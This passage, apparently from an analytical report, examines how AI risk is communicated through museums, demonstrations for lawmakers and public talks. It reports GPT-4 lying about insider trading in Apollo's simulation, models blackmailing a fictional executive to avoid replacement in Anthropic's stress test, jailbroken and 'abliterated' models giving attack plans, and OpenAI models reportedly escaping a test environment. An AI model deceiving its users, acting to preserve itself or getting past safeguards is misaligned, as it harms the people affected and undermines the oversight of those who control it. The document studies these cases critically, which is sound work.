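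Fiction can also persuade people of the wrong thing. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Green and Brock found that readers who became absorbed in a story adopted more of the beliefs it implied, whether or not it was labelled as fiction. The Misalignment Museum's story implies that a sufficiently clever machine will come to regret killing people. Bostrom's thought experiment implies nearly the opposite. USA Art News quoted his statement that "artificial intellects need not share our human motivational tendencies", and his paper-clip maker would resist any attempt to change its goal, however clever it became. Other works in the museum presented the machine as hateful. One on the lower floor wrote spiteful messages about humanity, and an altar called *Church of GPT* let people kneel and talk to a booming, menacing god that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.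 A visitor could leave believing that dangerous AI is malicious, remorseful or indifferent, but Bostrom's paper-clip argument is only about indifferent AI.

It is uncertain whether the show reached outsiders. One exhibit was a bathtub full of pasta, a pun on PASTA, an acronym from a 2021 blog post about AI that automates scientific research. CNBC's reporter found such exhibits inscrutable to outsiders but noted that other attendees got the reference. Seconds after the reporter spoke to the machine god, two people behind began trying to trick it into ignoring its instructions, a known way of attacking chatbots. They clearly already knew a good deal about language models. Their knowledge did not work against one of Kim's aims, which was to make people in the technology industry think harder about their own work. Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that a warning works best on people who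 can do something about the threat, and engineers at AI companies can do more about AI risk than most people can.

Later artists have used similar comedy with other targets. The American artist Beeple showed *Regular Animals* in Berlin in 2026. In it, robot dogs with silicone heads of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others roam a gallery and excrete printed photographs that AI has altered to suit each head's view of the world (AP, *Robot dogs with Musk and Zuckerberg heads roam around Berlin gallery*, 2026). Beeple explains in Neue Nationalgalerie's *Beeple. Regular Animals* that the owners of algorithms can change what everyone sees without asking a parliament. This idea is clear enough from the text on the wall, but it is uncertain how many people understand it from the dogs alone. *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film about killer drones, uses fiction without the comedy.

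### The money and the change of mission

An anonymous donor paid for the first run of the Misalignment Museum. On opening night, the investment firm Factorial Funds pledged $250,000, and Kim hoped to raise $2.5 million by 1 May for a larger, permanent home. The museum's tax filing for 2023, reproduced in Intellispect's *Misalignment Museum*, lists $609,200 in contributions, about a quarter of that target. The museum spent $266,332 that year, half of it on Kim's salary and less than $6,000 on advertising.

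The museum's run in the Mission District ended in May 2023, and some of the works went on private display in the Salesforce Tower. The Korea Daily incorrectly reported that the museum had become permanent, thanks to a good reception and sponsorship from the building's owner. In August the museum held a donor party with a set by the musician Grimes and AI-generated cocktails. According to Haute Living's *Misalignment Museum Fundraiser 2023* (2023), the guests included some of the world's most prominent technology founders. The museum then ran again, free of charge, at Thrive City, the plaza around the arena of the Golden State Warriors basketball team. Funcheap's *SF's AI-Themed "Misalignment Museum" Opening at Thrive City* gives the dates as 21 September to 19 November.

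The museum also changed how it described itself. In 2023 it wrote on its website that it hoped to build support for "risk mitigation measures", as quoted in Blooloop's *AI says 'sorry' for destroying humanity in new exhibition* (2023). That aim is persuasive and political, despite what Kim said about not dictating opinions. By February 2025 the museum had added "AI" to its name, and its description in Chase Center's *Misalignment Museum* (2025) no longer mentioned risk. Its stated purposes were to increase knowledge of AI, preserve and archive the technology, and explore it as an artistic medium. That month's event was a three-day family games zone run with Nex Playground, a maker of motion-controlled video games.

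The public record contains no sign that a funder asked for the softer message. Engineers at OpenAI and Meta had helped Kim prepare the first show, and staff at Microsoft, Google and Nvidia had praised it, when the sign in the window still apologised for the extinction of most of humanity, so they evidently didn't mind the theme. An audience of families and basketball fans in the plaza is reason enough to drop it. Critics who regard talk of extinction as advertising could point out that the industry seems to have enjoyed the original version, but enjoying a joke about one's work is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

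The museum closed on 17 February 2025. Its hosts said they would announce new opening dates that March, but it seems not to have reopened. In the summer of 2026, Austin Chen of Mox, a San Francisco venue, wrote in a comment on another project that he thought Mox was in talks to host the museum.

### The plan for an AI Safety Museum in Berlin

Chen was commenting on a proposal for an AI Safety Museum by Justin Shenk, an AI safety researcher who was seeking donations for it on the funding website Manifund. Shenk planned a temporary exhibition in Berlin in November 2026 as a pilot for a show that could travel to conferences and other museums, and eventually for a permanent institution. He argued that good teaching material on AI risk existed online, but that the public, politicians, journalists and teachers had nowhere to see it together in person.

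The proposed exhibits are more like those in a science museum than those in an art gallery. In "Can I pause the AI?", visitors would try to interrupt a running system to get a feel for corrigibility, the researchers' term for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In another exhibit, they would guess how many years it will take to automate various tasks and then see expert forecasts. A wall of expert disagreement would show where well-qualified people differ and why. This is an unusual thing for a safety campaigner to propose, because it gives visitors reasons to doubt the campaigner. It may also protect the museum's reputation, since visitors who later meet a sceptical professor will already know that some experts disagree.

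Shenk asked for at least $39,000 to cover three months of his own salary, materials, computing and a short engagement with a museum designer. With $54,000 he could employ the designer for longer. His target was more than 500 visitors. An earlier draft, Manifund's *AI Safety Museum*, had asked for $50,000 to $80,000 and aimed for only 100 visitors. The projected cost per visitor fell from between $500 and $800 to between $78 and $108, mostly because Shenk had raised the target. It's hard to put much weight on a figure that depends so heavily on projected attendance.

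The proposal's other measures of success were 1,000 "high-value people" reached online, a documented template that others could copy, and at least two placements for 2027 agreed or under serious discussion. None concerned what visitors would learn or believe. The host, AI Safety Berlin, is a network of people who already work on the subject, and it rents desks in a shared office, according to its *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC*. Few strangers visit such a place, so it was also uncertain who would come.

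One of the risks Shenk listed was that the exhibits might be no better than existing online demonstrations. One supporter added that sloppy work might do more harm than good. As of 5 December 2026, the project's page had no report that the exhibition had opened and no visitor numbers.

### Exhibitions that start somewhere else

Most exhibitions about AI don't start from the possibility of catastrophe, and some of them draw far larger crowds. *AI: More than Human*, which Suzanne Livingston and Maholo Uchida curated for the Barbican arts centre in London in 2019, runs from Shinto beliefs and the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace to present-day machines. It was still touring in 2025, when it reached the Frost Science museum in Miami with Amazon as a local sponsor. More than 50,000 people had visited by the end of June (according to Loughborough University's *AI*, an entry in an online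 catalogue of exhibitions), which is a hundred times the Berlin target.

Amazon sells AI services, but its money is unlikely to have shaped most of the content, because the curators had designed the show six years earlier. A sponsor can still affect which exhibitions a museum books. A visitor who suspects this has reason to discount a reassuring display in an Amazon-supported hall, but has reason to discount an alarming one only if alarm also helps sell AI.

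Government sponsors can have an interest too. Until the end of 2025, the Deutsches Technikmuseum, Berlin's museum of technology, housed an exhibition from a federal ministry's programme to make Germany more competitive in digital technology. Visitors could try out AI systems and ask about their risks, but the organisers' stated aim was to strengthen trust in AI, according to visitBerlin. The exhibition tried to persuade visitors as much as the Misalignment Museum did, but in the opposite direction. At Dataland, a museum of AI art in Los Angeles, the artist Refik Anadol presents the technology as a creative partner and describes his work as a 50-50 collaboration between people and machines, according to NPR's *'Machines are collaborators' at this new museum of AI art* (2026).

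Science Gallery London's exhibition *AI: Who's Looking After Me?* ran from 2023 to January 2024. The artists' group Blast Theory showed a film of three cats living with a robotic arm that gradually learned which games each cat liked. Visitors had to decide whether they would trust such a machine with their own pet. The Conversation described other works about biased images, the environmental impact of smart devices and the people who label data for AI systems. Ordinary people can make worthwhile judgements about these questions without a theory of superintelligence.

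The exhibition with the clearest consequence was *Training Humans*, which the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen opened at the Fondazione Prada in Milan in September 2019. It was about the photographs that engineers use to teach machines to recognise people. An accompanying website, ImageNet Roulette, let anyone upload a portrait and see how a system trained on ImageNet, a large and influential collection of labelled pictures, classified it. Some of the labels were racist or sexist insults, and many people posted their results on social media. Within days, ImageNet's researchers announced that they would remove about 600,000 pictures, roughly half of those in its categories for people.

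However, the researchers also said that they had been working on the problem for a year, so Crawford and Paglen may have hurried the announcement, or made it impossible to back away from, without causing the clean-up. Their project still had advantages that the Misalignment Museum lacked. People could see a real harm in seconds, on their own faces, and a small group of identifiable people could fix it. Nobody has equivalent power over misaligned superintelligence. A much closer parallel in AI safety is the exhibition that campaigners held for members of the US Congress in 2025, because its visitors could write laws.

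### What a visitor study would measure

The only published attendance figure for the Misalignment Museum is 100 tickets for the opening night, which sold out within two days. The hosts of its second run wrote in Chase Center's *Thrive City Announces Misalignment Museum Grand Opening* (2023) that people from all over the world had enjoyed the first one, but gave no attendance figure. Press coverage is better documented, but it reflects what editors find interesting, and a museum presented as the work of a penitent robot was very likely to attract it.

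At the exhibition's opening, one technology worker told Mission Local that he was excited about AI, and another half-jokingly called humans an "incubator" for the next intelligence. A third visitor, who had a master's degree in computer engineering, thought worry was reasonable but difficult, "because it's very far away". All three could have held these views before they arrived, so their remarks show that the audience was mixed but not whether the exhibition affected it.

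Museum researchers have better methods, the simplest of which is to follow visitors discreetly and time them. In *Paying Attention* (1997), Beverly Serrell compared 108 exhibitions and found that visitors typically spent less than 20 minutes in each, whatever its subject or size. If an AI exhibition depends on visitors following 19 plot points, or reading the label beside a bathtub of pasta, most of them will probably miss something essential.

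John Falk and colleagues developed personal meaning mapping in the 1990s to find out what people learn from a visit. Visitors write down whatever a word or phrase brings to mind, then return to the same sheet after the visit with a different colour of ink. Researchers compare the range and depth of the ideas before and after. If the phrase were "dangerous AI", they could see whether people who wrote "evil robots" at the entrance added anything about badly specified goals at the exit. This would help distinguish understanding from alarm, since someone could leave the Misalignment Museum much more frightened but no better informed, or could fully understand the paper-clip argument and reject it.

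Effects other than knowledge are also worth measuring. In the American Alliance of Museums' *A Colossal Mirror*, staff of the Denver Art Museum name critical thinking, emotion and imagination as aims of their exhibitions. Kim has a similar aim, to make people reflect. A study of an exhibition about AI risk would also need to ask visitors how likely they think the danger is, how much they trust the organisers, who they think paid for the show, and which policies they support. The Berlin pilot could collect some of this without a questionnaire, since its automation exhibit would already ask visitors for forecasts. Organisers would only need to put a second copy by the exit so that visitors could answer again.

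Questioning the same visitors before and after an exhibition can create demand effects. A simple remedy is to randomly assign half the visitors to be questioned before they enter and the other half as they leave. Everyone still sees the exhibition, and nobody can adjust a second answer to fit the first. Outside interviewers would help with any remaining demand effects.

The method needs a fair number of people. Suppose that the Berlin pilot had its 500 visitors, that all of them took part, and that about half of each group of 250 said they were worried about AI. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

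1.96 × √(0.25/250 + 0.25/250) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 percentage points either way. A real shift of 5 points would be lost in the noise. With Miami's 50,000 visitors, the margin would be under 1 point, so a large touring show could detect effects that a small safety exhibition never could. It would cost little to add a few questions about risk to a show that already has the crowds.

Exit surveys also don't show whether an exhibition has a lasting effect. Organisers could email visitors a few months later to ask what they remember and whether they have acted on it, such as by raising a concern at work. People who had been moved would be more likely to reply, so the results would overstate the exhibition's effect. Allocating tickets by lottery and comparing winners with losers would reduce this bias, provided that organisers tried equally hard to reach both groups. The Misalignment Museum required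 reservations for guaranteed entry to its second run, so it already had part of the system a lottery would need. Any effect found this way would apply to people who wanted to visit a museum about AI, many of whom, in San Francisco, built the technology for a living.

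## Live demonstrations for lawmakers and officials

Members of Congress can write laws about AI, but they and their staff have hardly any time for the subject. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former colleague of Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy (CAIP), recalled his estimate that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A live demonstration is one way to use those minutes, since watching an AI system do something alarming takes less time than following an argument that it might. But the audience sees only what the presenter chose to prepare, and seldom has time to ask what the presenter left out.

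### Insider trading at the UK summit

Members of a UK government taskforce presented an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, at the government's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* describes the set-up, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a trader at an invented investment firm. Employees sent it messages saying that the firm was struggling, gave it a tip about another company's merger and pointed out that trading on such a tip was illegal. GPT-4 agreed that it should not use the tip. It made the trade anyway after another message about the firm's troubles, and denied using inside information when asked.

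Apollo Research stated in *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it ran the test in a simulation and that nobody traded real shares. GPT-4 behaved this way consistently when Apollo repeated the test. But Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that his team had to look for such a scenario and that it was "hard-ish to find", which he thought "a little bit soothing". He called the behaviour "more of an accident" than a plot.

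The headlines included little of this. *Fortune*'s headline, *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023), did not mention that this happened in a simulation. Computing's headline, *Rogue AIs' risk to humanity now demonstrated, claim researchers*, made a stronger claim, although Hobbhahn had said that the models of the time could not deceive people "in any meaningful way".

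Other demonstrators have used props. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a small black box of test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. Assembling them correctly is much of the difficulty, and a box of test tubes can't show how hard that step is.

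### The exhibition in the Rayburn building

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which is separate from the Center for AI Safety, brought teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building on 24 February 2025. Visitors tried some of the exhibits. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and "many" congressional staffers attended, according to CAIP's press release *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), which gives no attendance figure. The release lists tools that designed new viruses, created audio deepfakes and "misrepresented drone deployments".

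MIT AI Alignment's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI* describes a student group's two exhibits. One was an automated system that gathered public information about businesses, called them and held a conversation in a synthetic voice. The students warned that criminals could use such calls for fraud, or make thousands of them to tie up emergency lines or congressional offices. They planned to play recordings of calls to businesses that had volunteered, and to make a live call when feasible.

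The second exhibit, on strategic deception, drew on published research in which an AI model concealed its preferences when it detected human oversight. The students concluded that AI systems have the ability and the tendency to deceive, which is a broad claim to rest on one model. They also asked for mandatory outside audits and for proof of safety before companies develop a system. Witte's work on fear appeals supports offering a remedy along with a threat, but a staffer who dislikes the remedy may start to distrust the exhibit.

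The organisers later described the exhibits in stronger terms. The Center for AI Policy's *Events* page says the exhibits let visitors see how AI can "design bioweapons, seize control of armed drones, and control humanoid robots". The two lists may refer partly to different exhibits, but a new virus is not necessarily a weapon, and misreporting where drones are is a lesser feat than seizing them. Someone who knew only the later description would overestimate what staffers saw.

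CAIP said at the time that it was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation. A few months later, Green-Lowe said in an appeal for donations that Foster had toured the exhibition for half an hour. He also reported 406 congressional meetings and three cases in which offices had accepted the group's edits to draft bills. Those bills belonged to the previous Congress, which ended seven weeks before the exhibition, so the exhibition can't have influenced them. The clearest result he gave was that the exhibitors' network had grown from 14 colleges to 25.

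The appeal failed and CAIP closed in 2025. Kraus, in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, blamed a lack of funding and listed eight bills that the group had endorsed but Congress had not passed. The former colleague who wrote *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* said of the group's impact that "we don't really know", but guessed that the exhibition had left Foster slightly more interested. Foster has since attended other AI safety events, but he had supported this one and given its opening remarks, so he was hardly a sceptic beforehand. The guess is still more believable than the press release, because the former colleague was asking readers to fund this kind of work and had an incentive to claim more.

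### CivAI's demonstrations

Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, two software engineers, founded the nonprofit CivAI after ChatGPT appeared. They aim to make the threat personal. At an event for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025, they showed simulated phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and invented news stories, all made with public tools and details from sources such as LinkedIn profiles. California Assembly member Josh Lowenthal let them clone his voice and image. He called the result "strikingly accurate" and the presentation a "wake-up call", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

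CivAI has also presented to staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, police in the Washington area and a group of state lawmakers from around the country. An Arizona official used its training tool with election staff from the state's 15 counties, and said more people now told him they really understood the issue. Unlike the MIT students, CivAI's founders don't recommend particular policies. This should make them seem less like lobbyists, but it leaves worried lawmakers to work out a response without their advice.

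These fraud demonstrations have an advantage over most AI risk messages because the audience can judge them; Lowenthal, for example, knows what his own voice sounds like. CivAI's private biology demonstrations are harder to assess. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, published in January 2026, describes an app that got well-known AI models to give what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. CivAI had shown it about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees.

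The reporter, who was not a biologist, warned readers that he could not confirm that the instructions would work. Google said it could not verify research it had not been able to review, and that an expert would need to assess the answers. Hiregowdara replied that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct". Expert review is the right kind of check, but the public has to rely on CivAI's account of it. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the material for others to verify would also make it available to anyone who wanted to use it.

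Hiregowdara said that senior staff at a congressional office that dealt with national security were shocked, because lobbyists from a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such behaviour. This account also comes only from CivAI.

### The House briefing on models without safeguards

On 22 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door demonstration open to all House members. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that works for the Department of Homeland Security. According to Politico's report, which the committee republished as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), NCITE compared ordinary models with "abliterated" ones, whose mechanism for refusing requests has been disabled. In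 research that NCITE gave to reporters, both kinds of model were asked to plan an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

Members could also question the models themselves. Battafarano, in *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on "Jailbroken" AI Risks*, says that members and NCITE's students prompted the models with scenarios involving attacks and explosives. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Representative Gabe Evans said that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how easily anyone could get most of the tools.

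The comparison was a good way to show what safeguards do, since one model refused the request and the other answered it with a plan. It could not show whether the plan was any good, because a model without safeguards will answer a question about nuclear bombs whether or not it knows anything useful. The main obstacle to building a bomb is also getting the nuclear material. NCITE concealed the models' names, which made misuse harder but prevented members from asking the developers for their side.

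The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that collects news of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor logged the demonstration at the briefing under the title *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026). Anyone who counts entries in such a database to see whether AI is causing more harm will need to exclude demonstrations first.

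### What a demonstration can prove

A demonstration can refute a claim that something can't happen, as in CivAI's story about the lobbyists. If a company says that its guardrails prevent a model from giving certain instructions, one real counterexample proves it wrong. But the models that CivAI showed TIME were from an older generation, and the companies had since tightened their safeguards, so a lobbyist talking about newer models might have been telling the truth. However, Gross (2025), in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, saw CivAI do much the same thing with a model that was only a few months old at the time. It is not public which version the shocked staffers saw.

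A demonstration does not show how often a behaviour occurs. The presenter picks an example because it works, so the audience sees the same thing whether the behaviour occurs in half of all conversations or one in a million. Rare behaviour can still matter, since an AI system that did something harmful in one task out of a million would do so about a thousand times in a billion tasks. But a lawmaker needs some idea of the rate to decide whether to ban a product or ask for a repair.

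The demonstration also doesn't show that the result would work outside the room. Hansen told Gross that recreating a virus would still take many challenging steps, including getting laboratory equipment and rare materials. The audience doesn't learn how much AI adds to what a person could already do, which specialists call uplift, because NCITE compared a model with safeguards to one without. To measure uplift, it would have had to compare people using the altered model with people using a search engine and a library.

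CivAI has tried to quantify uplift by estimating how many people could recreate a virus like polio. It estimates that 30,000 people could have done so in 2022 with publicly available tools, that AI had raised this to 200,000 by 2025, and that the figure could reach 1.5 million in 2028. A nearly sevenfold increase in three years would be alarming if true, and telling lawmakers about it is more useful than telling them that a chatbot gave an answer. However, nobody can directly count the people who could do this but have never tried, and Gross reports the figures without explaining how CivAI reached them.

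Experts disagree about uplift even when they assess nearly the same systems. Anthropic runs trials in which independent experts assess how much a model could help a novice, and by its measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in CivAI's app, fell short of the danger threshold. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* reports that an updated version of that model and two others gave accurate guidance on a comparable task. The disagreement centers on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that laboratory workers pick up by doing the work. If it is essential, accurate instructions don't help a novice much. The RAND researchers think people overrate its importance, and point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. A live demonstration can't settle this because the audience sees only text on a screen, and no one attempts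 the laboratory work.

### How a stress test became a headline

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional supervisor in a test. *Agentic Misalignment*, a fuller account published the following month, covers 16 models from several companies. Each model played an email assistant at an invented firm, with instructions to serve American interests. The model learned from the firm's emails that the firm was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model that day with one that had opposing goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

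The researchers then ruled out alternatives to blackmail with emails implying that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, the models did not use blackmail. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use, and wrote that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them.

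The results also varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Claude's 96%, but GPT-4o was at 15%, two other models were at about 10%, and Llama 4 Maverick was at zero until the researchers added to its prompt. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that all the leading models behaved similarly. In a commentary on law and policy, LawAI called blackmail "nearly ubiquitous" and gave a range of 79% to 96% across five models. Anthropic contributed to this impression, because the first chart in its post shows five models with exactly that range. Those five average 86%, compared with 62% for all 16 models.

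By 2026, a headline could omit the test altogether. Someone who saw only the Gulf News headline *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* might think Claude had threatened real people. The article does describe the experiment, but many people read only headlines.

Even an accurate 96% is easy to misread, because it is the rate within one scenario that the researchers built to produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, one of them, wrote that they had gone through hundreds of prompts before they triggered it in Claude, a remark quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. Imagine that they had tried 200 separate scenarios, that one produced blackmail 96% of the time and that the rest never did. The rate across everything they tried would be

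0.96 / 200 = 0.0048

or about half of one percent. Even that would not be the rate in ordinary use, since researchers looking for trouble don't choose scenarios at random.

Anthropic's researchers responded to the charge that the scenario was contrived. They wanted to find dangerous behaviour before it appeared in real use, and they left the models only one way out so that they could compare a single kind of misconduct across many systems. Lynch was surprised that prompts he had tuned on Claude also worked on other companies' models, which suggests a shared weakness. Claude also misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, the opposite of what one would expect if it was only playing along. Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, argued that the case was frightening because the model seemed to be protecting itself rather than some higher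 goal. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* defends the strange set-up on the grounds that real users and faulty software also put models in bizarre situations.

This is a good defence of the research. A stress test can show that safety training fails somewhere, which is what Anthropic concluded, and engineers need to know that. Critics fairly complained, though, that the researchers never said clearly which real situation the scenario stood for. The defence is also much weaker when applied to putting 96% at the top of an article, since the public will take it as a forecast. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives policymakers a better summary: "These are stress tests, not ordinary interactions."

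Reading about such tests seems to change minds. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans three warnings about AI, including Anthropic's post, and their views shifted substantially. The experiment can't separate the effect of the blackmail story from that of the other two texts. It suggests that humanlike wording is not the main problem, because describing AI in humanlike terms made little difference to what readers in other groups thought.

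Demonstrations also go out of date. The 96% figure comes from a 2025 model. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests and described new failures in other simulated workplaces.

### Practices that protect credibility

A presenter can avoid most of these problems, though this usually makes the demonstration less dramatic. The easiest precaution is to describe the set-up, including which model it is, how old it is, whether someone has removed its safeguards, and which parts are recordings. The conditions should go in the same sentence as the result, because journalists may quote only one sentence. For example, "In a simulated company where we had blocked every alternative, the model chose blackmail" is hard to turn into a story about real threats.

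Presenters should next give base rates, including how many scenarios they tried, how many produced the behaviour and how often it occurred in each. It would also help to know how hard the prompt pushed the model. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how "agentic" a prompt is, meaning how strongly it encourages the model to act on its own, so that people could compare test prompts with those that businesses use.

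Demonstrations should also include cases where the feared harm does not occur. Llama's score of zero makes Anthropic's other figures more believable, since a test that every model failed might only show that the test was rigged. At the Rayburn exhibition, a call in which the shopkeeper noticed the synthetic voice would have shown staffers some of the limits of phone fraud. Hobbhahn told the BBC that deception was hard to find. His organisation tests AI for deception and gains little from saying this, which by the usual theory of source credibility is a reason to believe the rest of what it says.

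Letting the audience choose the inputs, as NCITE did, shows that the presenter didn't rehearse a single lucky example. This works best when people ask about something they know. A former prosecutor can tell whether advice on committing fraud is sound, but few members of Congress can judge an answer about nuclear weapons. For subjects too dangerous to check in public, presenters could name the outside experts who reviewed the material and let them give their own assessments. CivAI could do this without releasing any instructions.

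### Evidence of effect on lawmakers

Lowenthal's "wake-up call" comment and the House members' remarks after the April 2026 briefing are first-hand evidence that the audiences paid attention and were alarmed. The organisers are the only source for the shocked staffers in CivAI's story and for Foster's increased interest. The public record of these events doesn't show any lawmaker citing a demonstration as the reason for sponsoring a bill or casting a vote.

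Some of the alarm predated the NCITE briefing. Six days earlier, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with no demonstration. Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Several members were worried about Mythos, a new Anthropic model whose release the company had limited because of its strong hacking abilities, and NCITE's audience had been reading the same news.

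OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Homeland Security Committee in the same week as NCITE, and Garbarino was already holding private roundtables with technology executives, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In April he opened a joint investigation into the security risks of Chinese AI models, and his committee heard from AI and cybersecurity leaders again in June. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) covers both but does not link either to the demonstration.

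Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the committee a live demonstration in May of Mythos finding flaws in software. An aide who attended told CyberScoop that it had "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies, so that they could fix weaknesses before enemies found them. That may be sensible policy, but it would have the government use products like Anthropic's own, which is a reason to consider who is giving a demonstration as well as what it shows.

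A real incident had a more visible effect than any of the demonstrations. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised other organisations' systems, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In August, Ogles and his Democratic counterpart wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing, citing the incident (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Ogles had attended the NCITE session in April, which may have made him quicker to react, but he would have had good reason to write the letter anyway.

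Despite the alarm, Congress had still not passed a major AI law by the autumn. In September, some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). At the end of the month, Speaker Mike Johnson joined AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

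## Public talks and surveys taken before and after them

Far more people have heard the argument about AI risk through lectures, mostly in recordings, than through any museum or congressional briefing. View counts don't measure whether a talk changed anyone's mind, and few organisers have tried to find out. The most detailed attempt was at Harvard University in March 2026, and the speaker was also one of the study's two authors.

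### From TED to the Reith Lectures

Bostrom, the philosopher who came up with the paper-clip story, spoke at the TED conference in 2015. He cited a survey in which AI experts' median guess for when human-level machine intelligence would arrive was 2040 or 2050, and argued that researchers should work out how to control such a machine before anyone builds it. The writer Sam Harris spoke on a similar theme at a TED event in 2016. He complained that people find the subject fun when it ought to frighten them, and admitted that he had no solution except to ask more people to think about it.

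In 2021 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series. His four lectures covered weapons and jobs as well as loss of control. He also proposed building machines that are unsure what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke for only a few minutes at TED in April 2023. He predicted that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone and said he had no realistic plan. The best he could suggest was an international ban on the largest AI training runs.

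Under Witte's model of fear appeals, Russell's lectures should have been the most effective of these talks at turning fear into action, because they described a remedy that could be carried out. However, the remedy was for AI researchers to carry out, and most of the BBC's listeners were not AI researchers. None of these talks seems to have had surveys taken before and after it, so the prediction remains untested.

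### "The AI Dilemma" and its statistic

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, were already known for criticising social media in the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma*. They gave a talk, "The AI Dilemma", to a private gathering of technologists in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. The description of the talk's video, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*, urged viewers to ask their political representatives for hearings and safeguards.

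The recording of the talk has had 3.6 million views, according to the Center for Humane Technology's page *The AI Dilemma*. The page, which ends with a request for donations, also says the talk informed briefings to governors and galvanised safety teams inside technology companies. It names no governor or company, so an outsider can easily check only the view count.

The Center for Humane Technology recording opens by comparing AI to the Manhattan Project. According to its transcript, half of AI researchers believe there is "a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct" because people can't control AI. Tristan Harris also promoted this figure online with a picture of a crashed aeroplane.

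For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. The group put some questions only to random subsets of respondents. In one, respondents estimated how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". Their median answer was 10%. Other respondents answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and their median answer was 5%.

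This is odd, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls the higher figure "weirdly" high. The difference may be due to chance differences between the groups, or to the fact that a more specific story can feel more probable. The talk used the higher figure and left out disempowerment, so it presented answers that might have meant people permanently losing power as answers about everyone dying. Its "half of AI researchers" were half of those who had answered one version of the question.

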